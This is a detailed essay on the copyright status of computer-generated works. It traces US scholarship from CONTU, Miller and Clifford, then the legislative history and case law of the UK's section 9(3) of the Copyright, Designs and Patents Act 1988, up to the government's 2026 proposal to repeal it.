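Arthur Miller of Harvard was one of the four members of CONTU's subcommittee on new works, so he was judging his own commission when he published *Copyright Protection for Computer Programs, Databases, and Computer-Generated Works* in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1993. He asked whether anything had changed since the commission's report, and on computer-generated works his answer was essentially no. He discussed them for about seventeen pages, compared with about three in the commission's report, and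 still thought its approach was sound.

Miller relied on a prediction that, for the foreseeable future, people would contribute enough to works made with computers to support a copyright, even if their contribution became more remote than a painter's or a novelist's. This prediction could be checked, which made it a better reason than CONTU's uncheckable statement that computers are inert.

The 1993 forecast was mostly right for its time. Copyright lawyers could manage by finding the person behind programs such as David Cope's and Harold Cohen's. The forecast held until about 2022, a long time for a prediction about computers. By then, ordinary people could get a finished picture or story by typing a sentence. Researchers were already training neural networks on examples in 1993, and that work eventually made the forecast wrong.

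Miller's approach gives a less definite result for the lighthouse story than it seems to. Under it, the user is the author because the user employs the computer, provided that the user made at least a minimal creative effort. The line about the letter took some imagination, but it is unclear whether that is enough for a story of two thousand words. CONTU's wording suggests that it is, because it requires only some effort at the time of production. But the user put that effort into the line, not the story. Perritt's *Copyright for Robots?* recounts that commentators still disagree about whether a prompt or two can make the output original. If the line is not enough, applying Miller's approach would mean looking for the human contribution further back, with the programmers, who knew nothing about the story.

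### Clifford: nobody

Ralph Clifford, who had been a software consultant before he taught law, started his 1997 paper *Intellectual Property in the Era of the Creative Computer Program* from the claim that neural networks and other techniques were already letting computers create works independently, and that these works seemed to qualify for protection. In at least one case, the maker of such a program had registered a series of its musical compositions with the Copyright Office under his own name. This seemed to be the kind of application that the Office's examiners had foreseen in 1965.

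Clifford argued that the output of an autonomously creative program cannot be copyrighted. The user's claim was "highly dubious" because the user had not originated the expression and had made no specific creative effort, and the program could not claim copyright because only human beings can. The work therefore "presumably enters the public domain". He added that Congress could not change this by passing a law, because the Constitution lets it protect only the writings of authors.

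Under his proposal nobody owns the lighthouse story, not even the user, so anyone may print, film or sell it. If the user rewrites the ending, the user owns the new ending.

In *Creativity Revisited*, Clifford (2018) assessed his own 1997 forecasts. He judged his main thesis correct. Most scholars who had written since agreed with him, and the Copyright Office took the same position. No court had yet ruled on a work by artificial intelligence, but a federal appeals court had just held that animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act. He also claimed credit for predicting that the use of artificial intelligence would grow, though that was an easy prediction to make. And he thought he had been right that nobody needed to decide whether a machine could be a legal person.

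He now believed that he should have written more about patents, because people would use artificial intelligence more to invent than to write. He reasoned that poets, musicians and most prose writers expect little money and work for the satisfaction of it, and would lose that satisfaction if a machine did the writing. But a laboratory that has spent millions wants the result by the most direct route. His example was a material for cheaper lights, found at a California university by a systematic computer search and then made by people.

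This correction turned out worse than the original. Clifford was right about why poets write, but he overlooked how much writing and drawing people do without enjoying it. Advertisers, students and office workers want a finished page, and they took up generative models within months of the tools becoming available. In the same article, he remarked that a machine able to mimic human mental abilities seemed only a little closer than in the 1970s. He had studied computer science then and heard that such machines would exist within fifty years. He noted that the time was running out, but the fifty years end in the 2020s, and his teachers' forecast now looks better than he allowed.

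### Which proposal came nearest

A user who applied to register the lighthouse story in 2026 would get Clifford's answer, because the Copyright Office holds that prompts "convey unprotectable ideas" (January 2025 report, quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026). Samuelson's proposal would need a new Act, and Butler's probably would too. The Office has rejected the view, shared by Miller and CONTU, that a person who uses a computer is the author if they make a small creative effort.

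Clifford's reasons were also mostly right. He held that copyright needs a human author, and the appeals court agreed in 2025. He also held that using a program does not make someone its output's author, and the Copyright Office agrees in the case of prompts. His reasoning differs from theirs in two ways that matter in harder cases.

Clifford objected in 1997 that the user makes no specific creative effort, whereas the Copyright Office objects that the user lacks control. Both objections apply to a user who types one line. Jason Allen clearly made an effort with his hundreds of prompts, so he has an argument against Clifford's objection, but he has very little argument against the Office's when it comes to the image that Midjourney produced.

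The other difference is that Clifford thought the Constitution forbids copyright for machine output, whatever Congress may want. The ruling against Thaler left that question open. If Clifford is right, the Office's view that no new law is needed hardly matters, because Congress could not pass the kind of law that Samuelson's reasons support. It could perhaps create a right outside copyright for the people who pay for the machines.

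Butler deserves part of the credit because he saw, fifteen years before Clifford, that some machine-made works fall outside the law, though the two men disagreed about whether anything should be done about it. Clifford's argument also relied on the premise, doubtful in 1997, that programs were already creating on their own. The law turned out not to depend on that premise, since an examiner asks only whether a person determined the words and does not have to decide whether the program is autonomously creative.

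### Would a contract have settled it?

A practical lawyer could object that none of this mattered much, because companies own what their employees write, and a licence can say who owns the output when the programmer and user are strangers. In January 1997 a piece in Computer Law Strategist considered a programmer who builds a program with another programmer's toolkit, and pointed out that a sentence in the toolkit's licence would avoid the dispute. The Office of Technology Assessment's hypothetical MINSTREL lawsuit depended on there being no such sentence. The real disputes the Office had heard of, from a lawyer in 1985, were about the output of programs that laid out computer chips or translated code, and the businesses involved in such work can write contracts. Boyden's *Emergent Works* (2016) called the subject a "copyright koan", good for exercising students, that had never seemed very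 pressing until then.

The objection is sound for the dispute between programmer and user, which took up most of the scholarly effort. Later events support it, since the companies that run generative models mostly do not want to own the output. OpenAI's terms, for example, assign to the user whatever rights, "if any", the company has in it.

Those last two words matter because a contract can transfer a right but cannot create one, and it binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose the user publishes the lighthouse story and a rival website copies it. If the user sues, the rival, which never signed anything, will ask who wrote the story, and the company's terms don't settle that. Employment doesn't solve this either, because a magazine that employs the user takes the user's place as author, and the user was not the author of the story. Hedrick complained in 2019 that academics had focused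 on whether the machine, the programmer or the user should own such works, and had paid little attention to whether using artificial intelligence invalidates the ownership claim, which could matter far more to creative businesses.

Contracts were therefore a good reply to Butler, Samuelson and Miller as long as someone had clearly written the work, but they were never a reply to Clifford. Neither of the two American cases that have tested the subject involves a rival claimant. Nobody disputed that Thaler owned his machine, and no programmer has claimed Allen's picture. Allen's only opponent is the Copyright Office, and his suit was still pending when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) reviewed it in May.

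## How Britain came to legislate for works without an author, 1977–1988

In 1988 the British Parliament gave copyright to computer-generated works, which Ralph Clifford thought the American Constitution barred Congress from doing. Parliament faced no such limit. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act makes the person who arranged for a computer-generated work its author. Ong (2025), in *The UK’s Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works*, observes that British law had therefore accepted that a work could be protected without a human author long before large language models existed.

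For most of the previous decade, the government and its advisers had preferred the ordinary rules of authorship, in a committee report in 1977, a consultation paper in 1981 and a policy statement in 1986. Eighteen months after the policy statement, ministers introduced a Bill with a special rule for works without an author.

To compare the proposals, suppose a company's computer reads 200 river gauges every night and prints a table of flood warnings, which the company sells to farmers and insurers. Nobody at the company chooses the figures or looks at the table before it goes out. A competitor starts reprinting it, and the company wants to sue.

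### The ordinary rules

The reform of British copyright began with a committee under a High Court judge, Sir John Whitford, which reported in March 1977. The committee regarded the computer as a tool. It attributed authorship of a computer's output to the people who had devised the instructions and originated the data, who would often be joint authors. A year later CONTU cited the committee in support, but chose the person who uses the computer as the author. In the flood example, Whitford's approach points to the programmers, since no person originated the readings.

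In July 1981 the Department of Trade published a Green Paper, a government consultation document. According to A&O Shearman's *Ownership of AI-generated content in the UK* (2024), both the committee and the Department sought a general answer to who the author was, considering the creator of the program, the originator of the data and the person responsible for running the computer, alone or in combination. The Department noted that a work made with a computer needed sufficient skill and labour, like any other work. It did not explain how a judge should assess these when the machine had done most of the work.

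In April 1986 the Department of Trade and Industry gave up on making a general rule about authorship. In its White Paper setting out the policy, *Intellectual Property and Innovation*, the Department found that the lack of a rule caused "no practical problems". It wanted judges to decide each case by asking who, "if anyone", had provided the essential skill and labour. If nobody had, there was "no work warranting copyright protection" (quoted in Goold, 2021, *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works*).

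Under this policy, a judge might decide that the programmers' work was too remote from any one night's flood table. The table would then have no author, and the competitor could go on reprinting it.

The principle in the White Paper has aged well, and the US Copyright Office now takes much the same position on pictures that a machine produces from a prompt. The White Paper was also more careful than CONTU's 1978 report, because the Department allowed for the possibility that a computer's output might have no author. The Office of Technology Assessment, writing in the same year as the White Paper, wanted Congress to make a decision about that gap, which the British Department was content to leave open.

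### The newspaper grids

The Department's finding that there was no practical problem was reasonable in 1986, because an English judge had recently dealt with the point. In *Express Newspapers v Liverpool Daily Post* (1985), one newspaper publisher sued another over grids of letters printed for a prize game. A computer had generated the grids as sequences of five letters, so the judge had to decide whether they had an author.

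The judge, Whitford, held that the grids were literary works, as a table or a compilation can be, and that the computer was only the tool the programmer had used to produce them. The programmer's skill and labour had gone into preparing the sequences. Whitford thought calling the computer the author was as unrealistic as saying that a pen, rather than the person holding it, writes a book.

The comparison with a pen is the weak part of the ruling. A person with a pen chooses every letter, whereas the programmer chose the rules and had probably never thought of most of the five-letter sequences the computer printed, since nearly twelve million are possible. The finding about preparation is stronger, because a prize game works only if the letters produce a suitable number of winners, and somebody had to work out how to achieve that.

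Whitford was more generous to programmers than the US Copyright Office, whose 1984 manual refused protection to the pebbled linoleum. He gave the programmer copyright in the output because the programmer had designed the process. His approach would probably protect the flood table, and it would give the writer of the five-note tune program a good claim to all 1,074 tunes.

A cautious lawyer in 1986 could still have worried about the ruling. The dispute was between two newspapers, so Whitford did not have to choose between a programmer and a separate user. Under the ruling, a company that had bought its flood program from a software house might find that the software house's programmers had authored its tables. The ruling also came from one judge, who was applying a view his own committee had taken in 1977, so the courts had not examined the question independently.

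### The right that lobbyists asked for

*Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (*Intellectual Property Quarterly*, 2025) uses archival research to trace the rule to lobbying by people who feared that the Copyright Act of 1956 gave computer output too little protection where no person had directly controlled how the work was conceived and carried out. The American examiners' 1965 question about man and machine had also combined conception and execution. Whether or not the lobbyists knew of that question, they expected British judges to ask something like it and to refuse protection to works they attributed to the machine.

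They asked the government for a related right, similar to the protection of sound recordings and films. A record company owns the right in its recording because it organised the recording, even if it composed and sang nothing, provided it did not copy somebody else's recording. With a related right, the flood company could have sued its competitor by showing that it had set up the service, without finding a person who had written the table.

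The lobbyists were probably thinking of tables, listings, technical designs and other products that businesses already sold or relied on. The best clue is that they asked for the kind of right a record company has, which protects money and organisation. Other evidence from the period fits this, and nobody seems to have needed a right to protect a computer's poems. The only English case was about a newspaper's letter grids, and the actual disputes that the Office of Technology Assessment heard about in 1985 concerned chip layouts and translated code.

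The White Paper is unlikely to have reassured the lobbyists. The 1956 Act had no provision for computers, but ministers had now announced that some computer output would have no protection. This probably made a new rule look more urgent, although the government may have had other reasons for changing course. Kenneth Clarke, a trade minister, later told the Commons that the government had changed some of its policies since the White Paper, but he did not mention this one.

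The lobbyists' fear was mostly wrong as a legal prediction. According to the same article, British courts have been willing to extend ordinary authors' copyright to highly automated output, so section 9(3) is needed less and less. The lobbyists could have seen the start of this in 1985, but one ruling was not much for an industry to base its plans on.

### Ordinary copyright with a record company's terms

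Ministers gave the lobbyists most of the substance of a related right under a different name. The 1988 Act defines the producer of a sound recording as the person who undertakes "the arrangements necessary" for making it, and uses the same words to identify the author of a computer-generated work. It gives that author a fixed term of protection and none of the personal rights that writers and artists received. A&O Shearman cite the law professor Lionel Bently's view that the result is in substance a related right.

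But the drafters put the rule among the provisions on literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, which have copyright only if they are original. Sound recordings and films need not be original. If the drafters had listed computer output beside them as a separate kind of work, the flood company would have needed to show only that it had not copied its table.

A debate in the House of Lords on November 30, 1987 suggests why ministers might have avoided a separate right. The Act of 1956 had dealt with authors' works in one part and with recordings, films and broadcasts in another, and the new Bill removed the division. Lord Williams of Elvel, who led for the Labour opposition, asked why Britain was blurring a distinction that other European countries were trying to keep. Lord Beaverbrook, for the government, replied that owners of the second group of rights felt that people sometimes regarded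 them as second-class citizens, and that the Bill would improve their standing. The exchange, recorded in Hansard (1987), was not about computers, but a government that was removing one second-class category had little reason to draw attention to a new one.

### What ministers claimed

Lord Young of Graffham, the Secretary of State for Trade and Industry, sponsored the Bill, and a colleague introduced it in the Lords on his behalf on October 28, 1987, according to Hansard (1987). Peers debated its general principles on November 12. The debate is remembered for a claim made near its start, recorded in Hansard's *Lords Sitting of 12 November 1987* (1987), that this was the "first copyright legislation anywhere in the world" to attempt to deal specifically with "the advent of artificial intelligence". A later remark was that the Bill would allow people to invest in artificial intelligence systems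 "with confidence". A&O Shearman quote both remarks.

The claim to be first has held up well. New Zealand adopted a similar rule in 1994 and Ireland in 2000, as Goold notes, both following the British model. Whether the Bill dealt with artificial intelligence is a separate question, because Lord Young's sentence names no kind of work that a machine would soon make and, unlike Simon and Newell's forecast, gives no date.

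The Commons took up the Bill on April 28, 1988. Clarke told MPs that it took account of the advances of the past thirty years and that the government had "tried to anticipate future developments" where possible (Hansard, 1988). He was describing the whole Bill, whose 285 clauses also dealt with spare parts, patent agents and the royalties from *Peter Pan*, so the remark was not specifically about machine authorship under section 9(3). He told the House only that the chapters containing the definition of a computer-generated work held "technical provisions and various definitions". The question MPs asked him about computers during his speech concerned firms that rented out software.

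According to Goold, Bryan Gould, the Labour spokesman, praised the Bill in the same debate for getting to grips with computer-generated works "ahead of anybody else in the world". The praise was probably sincere, since an opposition spokesman had no obvious reason to flatter the government. It also meant that the opposition was not looking for faults in this rule. Clarke had already said that the Bill was free of party controversy.

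### Why the arranger has no moral rights

Lord Beaverbrook gave the plainest official explanation of the rule early in 1988, when he moved an amendment about moral rights. The Bill was adding these personal rights to British law, chiefly authors' rights to be named on their works and to object to distorted versions. In Hansard's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Bill [H.L.]*, he asked the Lords to exclude computer-generated works from both.

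Beaverbrook gave two reasons. The first was that there was no identifiable human author to claim the rights, an absence he called the essence of the definition. The second was that moral rights reflect the personal nature of creative effort, whereas the person who arranges for a computer-generated work "will not himself have made any personal, creative effort". The Lords agreed without debate. They had just voted 100 to 111 on how authors should claim the right to a credit, and they went on to argue at length about newspapers and their staff.

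Beaverbrook said there were "very obvious reasons" for the exclusion, but the Bill's drafters had left it out. Without the amendment, the flood company could apparently have insisted on being credited as the author of its table and objected if a newspaper mangled the figures. The omission was a small slip in a long Bill, but it suggests that the drafters had started from who should own computer output and had not fully worked out what it meant to call that person an author.

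The minister's explanation also reversed the 1986 White Paper, in which the government had said that a work made without human skill and effort did not deserve copyright. Less than two years later, he described a class of works whose legal author made no creative effort, and proposed to give that author copyright without moral rights.

### The question nobody asked

In the debate of November 1987, Beaverbrook had already told peers what "original" meant, after Lord Williams moved to delete the word from the Bill to find out. Beaverbrook said a work did not have to be novel, but its author had to have created it independently, with enough "skill, knowledge, creative labour, taste or judgment" to merit protection.

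His two statements are hard to reconcile. If a literary work needs an author who has used skill or judgment in creating it, and the author of a computer-generated work has made no creative effort, then under the Bill the flood table had an author but no copyright, because it lacked originality.

The 1988 Act has a fairly good defence. Beaverbrook's list uses "or", so skill or knowledge might be enough without creativity. In the same debate, Lord Lloyd of Hampstead reminded peers that the courts had accepted railway timetables as original. Someone who sets up 200 gauges and a program to read them has surely used as much skill as someone who compiles a timetable. Goold's answer is that if a person supplies the skill that makes a work original, that person is its human author in the ordinary way, and the work was not computer-generated. The defence therefore depends on a distinction between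 the skill of arranging and the skill of writing, and Beaverbrook did not offer one.

Ministers probably missed the problem because they had treated authorship and originality as separate questions, although section 9(3) joins them. Lord Howie of Troon, who published engineering magazines, described an article of his that an editor, some lawyers and the sub-editors had all altered, and he wondered who its author was. Beaverbrook replied that this was "quite separate" from the question of what is original. That is true of a magazine article, but the two questions merge for a work that nobody wrote, because British judges had always looked for originality in what an author did. No peer in that exchange asked how a work without a human author could pass the originality test.

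Lord Williams made the best forecast of the debate when he withdrew his amendment. He expected the Act to last twenty or thirty years and warned that the courts' idea of originality might change in that time. It changed from 2009, when British courts had to follow a European test that requires a work to be the author's own intellectual creation. That test makes the comparison with railway timetables much less useful. Section 9(3) has lasted longer than he expected, though the law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that the government announced in March 2026 that it intends to remove the protection.

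### Foresight or repair

A&O Shearman accept the ministers' account. They criticise the drafting but call Britain progressive and forward-thinking for encouraging innovation in artificial intelligence in 1987. The archival article supports a more modest reading, in which businesses worried about their computer output and asked for protection, and ministers granted it and then described the result as a response to artificial intelligence.

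The two accounts are closer than they look, because "artificial intelligence" meant something different to peers in the 1980s. In January 1984 the Lords debated the Alvey report, which had led to a government programme of research into advanced computing. One speaker described a new project that brought together a division of the manufacturer GEC, the artificial intelligence department of Edinburgh University and a national engineering laboratory (Hansard, 1984). Its system was to take in design concepts and turn out the finished product, along with the data for maintaining it. A competitor might want to copy both the designs and the data. Ministers who had this sort of system in mind could honestly say that a rule about business output was a rule about artificial intelligence.

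The Act has a parallel rule for computer-generated designs, under which the person who makes the arrangements for creating the design counts as the designer. In November 1988, shortly before the Bill became law, Lord Young asked the Lords to accept a change to both definitions, which had referred to a work or design generated by "a" computer. According to Hansard (1988), he explained that it "should not matter whether one computer is used, or several". The drafters were taking some care over how the text described computers while the originality problem was still in it.

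The strongest evidence of foresight is that the government went further than it needed to. A narrow right in tables and printouts would have met the need the lobbyists described. Parliament's rule covers literature, drama, music and art, and the ministers defending it accepted that works in any of these fields could exist without a human author. CONTU had denied this ten years earlier, and the White Paper had treated the lack of a human author as a reason to refuse protection. On this point, Lord Young's department showed more foresight than either.

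Its reasons for doing so were still mainly commercial. If ministers had expected machines to write stories, poems or songs, somebody in the department should have asked whether a work with no writer could be original. For business data in the 1980s the question hardly arose, because the courts protected almost any table that had taken some work. The government solved an ownership problem for companies like the one with the river gauges. Its rule depends on the absence of a human author and isn't limited to a type of machine or output, so a rule that suited flood tables also covers, at least on its wording, a story written by a chatbot.

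## Britain's section 9(3) in use, 1989–2026

Section 9(3) came into force in August 1989. Lawyers still rely on a single English judgment, about a pool video game, to predict how a court would apply it. The rule attracted little attention until generative models let anyone produce a picture without drawing. In March 2026 the government proposed removing it.

### The text

Under section 9(3) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, the author of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work is taken to be "the person by whom the arrangements necessary for the creation of ...". Section 178 defines a computer-generated work as one "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author".

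Suppose someone types "a heron standing in a red rowing boat at dawn" into an image service in December 2026 and keeps the first picture it returns. The user did not choose the heron's pose, the colour of the water or the position of the boat. If the picture is a computer-generated work with copyright, the copyright lasts until the end of 2076, because the term is fifty years from the end of the year in which the work was made, as Gervassis and Trapova (2022) explain in *UKIPO's public consultation on AI and IP*.

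Someone who painted the same scene by hand would have copyright for life plus seventy years. The painter would also have moral rights, which Lord Beaverbrook's amendment denies to owners of computer-generated works.

### Whose arrangements?

At least three parties could claim to have made the arrangements for the heron picture. The user thought of the subject and asked for it. A developer collected the training images and trained the model. Another company may run the service, paying for the computers and deciding which requests to accept. The picture needed all of them, so the word "necessary" does not help to choose between them.

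If "arrangements" means what it does for a record producer, who organises and pays for the session, the company running the service has a fair claim. But it set up its computers for all its customers, and only the user arranged for this picture. The developer can argue that training settled how the model draws herons and water, though nobody there decided anything about this heron.

The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the view that the author will usually be the person who entered the prompt. This is the most convenient answer, since the user may be the only person who knows the picture exists, but a judge could disagree.

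The companies' terms make the problem less pressing. OpenAI told the government that it does not claim copyright in what its models generate, and its terms give users any rights it does have. In the United States there may be no rights to give, but under section 9(3) the clause could transfer a fifty-year copyright.

### A pool game in court

Nova Productions launched its coin-operated pool game, Pocket Money, in 2002. Two rival pool games appeared the next year, after their designers had played Pocket Money at a trade exhibition. Nova sued over both. According to CMS's *Computer software copyright*, the rivals had never seen Nova's code, and Nova complained that they had copied what appeared on the screen.

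A programmer, Mr Jones, had drawn the parts of the picture with a mouse and on-screen brushes. The computer stored them as separate images, with the cue in many positions. During a game the program picked the right images and laid them over the table to build each frame, so nobody might ever have drawn a given frame as a whole.

In his High Court judgment of January 2006, published by The National Archives, Mr Justice Kitchin held that the frames were artistic works created either by Jones or by the program Jones had written. He did not need to decide which. If the program had created them, section 9(3) made Jones the author, because he had designed the elements of the game, devised the "rules and logic" behind each frame and written the program.

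The judge held that the player, who affected every frame by turning a knob and timing the shot, was not an author because he had contributed "no skill or labour of an artistic kind". Nor had the player made any of the necessary arrangements. In the judge's words, "All he has done is to play the game." An American court had rejected a similar argument about players in 1982.

A developer who wanted to own the heron picture would cite this ruling, since the developer built the system and the user typed one line. The user could fairly reply that Jones drew the balls and the cue and could have roughly described any frame in advance, while the developer of an image model drew nothing and never thought of a heron in a boat. Unlike the player of Pocket Money, the user also chose the subject of the picture. The judgment is a poor guide to a program that learned from other people's pictures, because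 it dealt with one whose author had designed nearly everything on the screen.

The case is also a weak precedent. The defendants did not dispute that the frames were artistic works, and Kitchin dealt with the point briefly, assuming that Jones had done all the creative work. Nova's claim would have failed whoever the author was. Nova listed twelve similarities with one game and thirteen with the other, but the judge found that only four and five of these, respectively, came from Pocket Money. Those were general ideas, such as a cue that pulses in time with a power meter, which copyright does not protect.

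The Court of Appeal upheld the decision on March 14, 2007. By then both sides accepted that each stored frame was a graphic work, but the court rejected Nova's argument that the sequence of frames had a further copyright. As an example, it said that a cartoon of Donald Duck running off a cliff would not infringe a cartoon of Felix the Cat doing the same. 5RB's *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors (CA)* does not list the authorship of the frames among the issues.

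Goold says the appeal judge, Lord Justice Jacob, decided that the arranger is whoever contributed artistic skill or labour. He infers that the courts treat making the arrangements and supplying the originality as the same thing. But the words about skill or labour come from Kitchin's High Court judgment, which Goold's own footnote cites, and they explain why the player was not an author. Kitchin dealt with the arrangements in a separate sentence, which suggests that he saw two questions. The case therefore supports Goold less than he thought, although Kitchin chose Jones largely because of what Jones had designed.

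### Goold's dilemma

Goold's main argument does not depend on the pool game. It goes as follows:

1. Section 9(3) applies only to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works.
2. Those works have copyright only if they are original.
3. A work can be original only if it has a human author.
4. A computer-generated work, by definition, has no human author.
5. So no computer-generated work can have copyright, and section 9(3) protects nothing.

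Suppose the user sues a website for copying the heron picture. The user has to show that the picture is original, and the obvious way is to point to the choices in the prompt. If the judge accepts those choices as enough, the user is a human author, so the picture is not computer-generated and gets ordinary copyright, with the longer term and moral rights. If the judge finds the choices too slight, the picture is not original and anyone can copy it. Either way, the user gains nothing from section 9(3).

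The claim that originality needs a human author is the step most open to dispute. The European test looks for the author's "personal touch". In a case about portrait photographs, an adviser to the European court wrote that "only human creations" qualify. In 2021 Goold thought it unclear whether British courts would return to the older test of skill, labour and judgment after Britain left the European Union. The Court of Appeal was still using the European test in November 2023.

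Goold, assuming there was no general artificial intelligence, argued that the older test would not rescue the rule because it is hard to imagine a computer's output as the result of skill. That argument looks much weaker now that models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which most people would readily call skilled. But the older cases also required a work to originate from its author, and it is hard to see how the machine's skill could make the picture the user's own.

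Section 9(3) could instead be read as an exception to the originality requirement, in which case the user would own the heron. Goold doubted that the wording allowed this and found no justification for it. Copyright exists largely because people might not make enough new works without it, and artificial intelligence was already making new works cheaper. On his account, the rule either has no effect or grants a monopoly over works that everyone should be free to use.

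### Replies to Goold

The government replies that Parliament clearly intended the rule to have some effect, so a court is unlikely to hold that it can never apply. This is a reasonable guess, since judges are reluctant to treat part of an Act as meaningless, but it does not help a judge decide whether the heron picture is original. The government concedes that, without case law, nobody knows what an original work by a machine would be.

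Ong describes the rule as a legal fiction that supplies an author where there is none, so that the work can meet the basic conditions for protection. On that reading, the arranger also counts as the author for the purpose of originality. This might have worked under the older test, since a judge could have counted the skill of setting up the system. It works less well under the European test, because a court would have to pretend both that the user created the heron and that the picture expresses the user's personality. Ong doubts that the rule suits modern generative models.

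Another possibility is that "original" means only "not copied" when nobody wrote the work. Goold compared this to Humpty Dumpty making words mean whatever he chose. The comparison is fair to a judge but not to Parliament, which can define words as it likes. Parliament gave "author" a special definition but did not do the same for "original", which makes the rule harder to defend.

The law lecturer Andres Guadamuz argued in 2017 that the rule was an exception to the originality requirement, that it made the law on computer-generated works clearer, and that other countries should adopt it. Goold answered that the law was still unclear, because nobody could be sure who the arranger was or whether a work had to be original. The heron picture supports Goold's view. Guadamuz makes a better case for having some rule than for having this one.

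Software now provides a stronger practical case. *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) cites Google's figure that AI generates 75% of its new code, and Greg Brockman's claim that the share at OpenAI is about 80%. Guadamuz argues that if such code has no copyright, a very profitable industry has lost the basis of its licences and valuations. The options he sees are to accept this or change the law, but he also raises the possibility that existing law can already deal with the problem. He notes that the rulings people usually cite against AI copyright are all American.

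Section 9(3) seems to fit the output of such a tool. The British Act treats a computer program as a literary work, so the rule covers code that no person wrote, and the company that ran the system would be the natural owner. Protecting such code is also much closer to what the lobbyists of the 1980s wanted than protecting a picture of a heron. The originality problem remains, though, and a company whose engineers planned and revised the code would do better to claim ordinary copyright.

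### Proposals to mend the rule

Yuvaraj's *Submission* (2025) to a government consultation proposed amending section 9(3) to cover generative models directly. He considers these models more than tools but not fully creative, and would protect outputs that show human input, such as prompts. This protection would not last as long as ordinary copyright, because the machine does most of the creative work. He thinks the present term is a balanced solution in principle, and recommends changes to address authorship and originality.

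Parliament could remove Goold's contradiction by amending the Act to say that a prompt is enough. But nearly every generated picture starts with a prompt. Unless the Act also required a prompt of some substance, it would protect almost all of these pictures for fifty years, which is a long time for a picture made in a few seconds. If it did require substance, judges would have to decide how much, which the US Copyright Office and Jason Allen are now disputing.

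Gervassis and Trapova, responding to an earlier consultation for a research centre at the University of Nottingham, proposed openly abandoning the originality requirement and replacing section 9(3) with a related right lasting two years. The right would prevent exact copying but allow adaptations. The website could not reprint the heron in 2027, but it could redraw it immediately and copy it freely from about 2029.

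This right is close to what the lobbyists had asked for, but much shorter, and it avoids the problems of authorship and originality. It also meets Goold's demand for a justification, at least in form, because it would reward people for bringing works to the public. Gervassis and Trapova attached the sensible condition that there be evidence that businesses would not otherwise generate works and would use a right if they had one.

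### From keeping the rule to proposing its removal

The government's consultation ran from October 29, 2021 to January 7, 2022. The options were to keep section 9(3) unchanged, remove it or replace it with a narrower right. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released, the government decided to keep it unchanged, because it had no evidence that the protection did harm and thought AI was at too early a stage to judge.

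On December 17, 2024, the government reopened the question of whether to keep section 9(3), in a consultation mainly about the use of copyright works to train AI. It preferred to remove the protection unless respondents produced enough evidence of its benefits. Little more was known about the rule's effects than in 2022, when the government had treated the lack of evidence as a reason to keep it.

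The government received 11,520 responses, fewer than half of which answered the questions about computer-generated works. In the online survey, 78% opposed keeping the protection as it was. Most responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters, so this figure partly measures how well the campaign was organised. The AI companies' responses are better evidence of weak support for the protection, since few said much about it and some, including OpenAI, suggested they would not miss it.

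Two other figures look more favourable to the rule. Of those who answered a question about legal clarity, 87% thought the legislation would benefit from it. Only 34% of respondents answered a question about how removal would affect their own organisation, and 41% of those expected a negative effect, which is about one in seven of all respondents. The most common written comment was that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better. Fear of confusion is a reason to draft a repeal carefully, but it does not show that anybody depends on the protection.

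In its report of March 18, 2026, the government proposed removing the rule. It explained that the rule's makers had wanted to cover statistical data, weather maps and the output of expert systems, as well as content generated by AI. Such data now probably has other protection, chiefly the database right that Britain adopted from European law in the 1990s. The flood company with its 200 river gauges could rely on that right if it had invested enough in the data. Making pictures and text by computer may have been costly in the 1980s, but it is now so cheap that people do not need copyright as an incentive.

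The point about cost is convincing for the heron picture but less so for a large program that coding agents work on for weeks, although a company has other reasons to pay for software it needs. The government also noted that the United States and China attract more investment in AI than Britain without such a rule. China is an awkward example, because courts there have protected some generated pictures anyway. In *Li Yunkai v Liu Yuanchun*, a court found that somebody who reposted an AI image had infringed copyright, because the person who generated it had determined certain details through the prompts.

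Removing the protection would probably not save human artists from having to compete with machines, though many respondents argued that it would. The heron picture would still exist, and a magazine could use it without paying anybody, which would make it a cheaper rival to an illustrator's work than before. Goold had already discussed the objection that free machine-made works would undercut human ones. He thought society would gain if they did, since the purpose of copyright is to get works made.

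Repealing section 9(3) would also have some odd results. Works that a person creates with AI as a tool would keep ordinary copyright. Sound recordings and films would keep theirs too, because neither needs to be original. The still picture of the heron would be free for anyone to copy, but a ten-second generated video of the same heron could have copyright as a film. To identify the film's producer, a court would still have to decide whether the user, the developer or the service made the necessary arrangements.

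The government proposed to keep monitoring the use of the protection and to remove it "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value". Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* called this conclusion "less than definite". According to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*, the government replied to a House of Lords committee on May 15 that it had no current plans to amend copyright legislation. *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* (2026), published by the law firm RPC in June, still described repeal as the preferred option.

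By the autumn it was unclear who would take the decision. On October 13 Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to the minister Ian Murray to ask which department was responsible for AI and copyright after a reorganisation. Her letter, House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), contains six questions on topics including digital replicas of performers, labelling and licensing, but none on computer-generated works. Section 9(3) remains in force, and the proposal to remove it has no date.

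### The countries that copied the rule

Section 9(3) was unique in 1988, but New Zealand and Ireland had similar rules by 2000. The British government lists India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore as countries with similar provisions. RPC calls the protection a "unique UK right", and Goold calls the provision unique shortly before naming two countries that copied it. A&O Shearman's description of Britain as one of the few countries with a specific framework is more accurate.

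The government's list omits Ireland, although the report is right that European Union law has no such rule. Singapore's inclusion is doubtful, since its Court of Appeal held in 2011 that copyright in horse-racing tables required a human author. India words its rule differently from Britain, defining the author as the person "who causes the work to be created", which seems to point more directly to the user who asked for the heron.

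Goold's dilemma is most serious in Ireland, where judges must apply the European test of originality. Judges in New Zealand, Hong Kong and India do not have to follow that test, so they have more room to find that an arranger's skill is enough. But the government reports that these rules, like the British one, are largely untested in court. Other legislatures evidently found section 9(3) attractive on paper, but they had no experience of it to go on when they copied it, because no British court had interpreted it by 2000.

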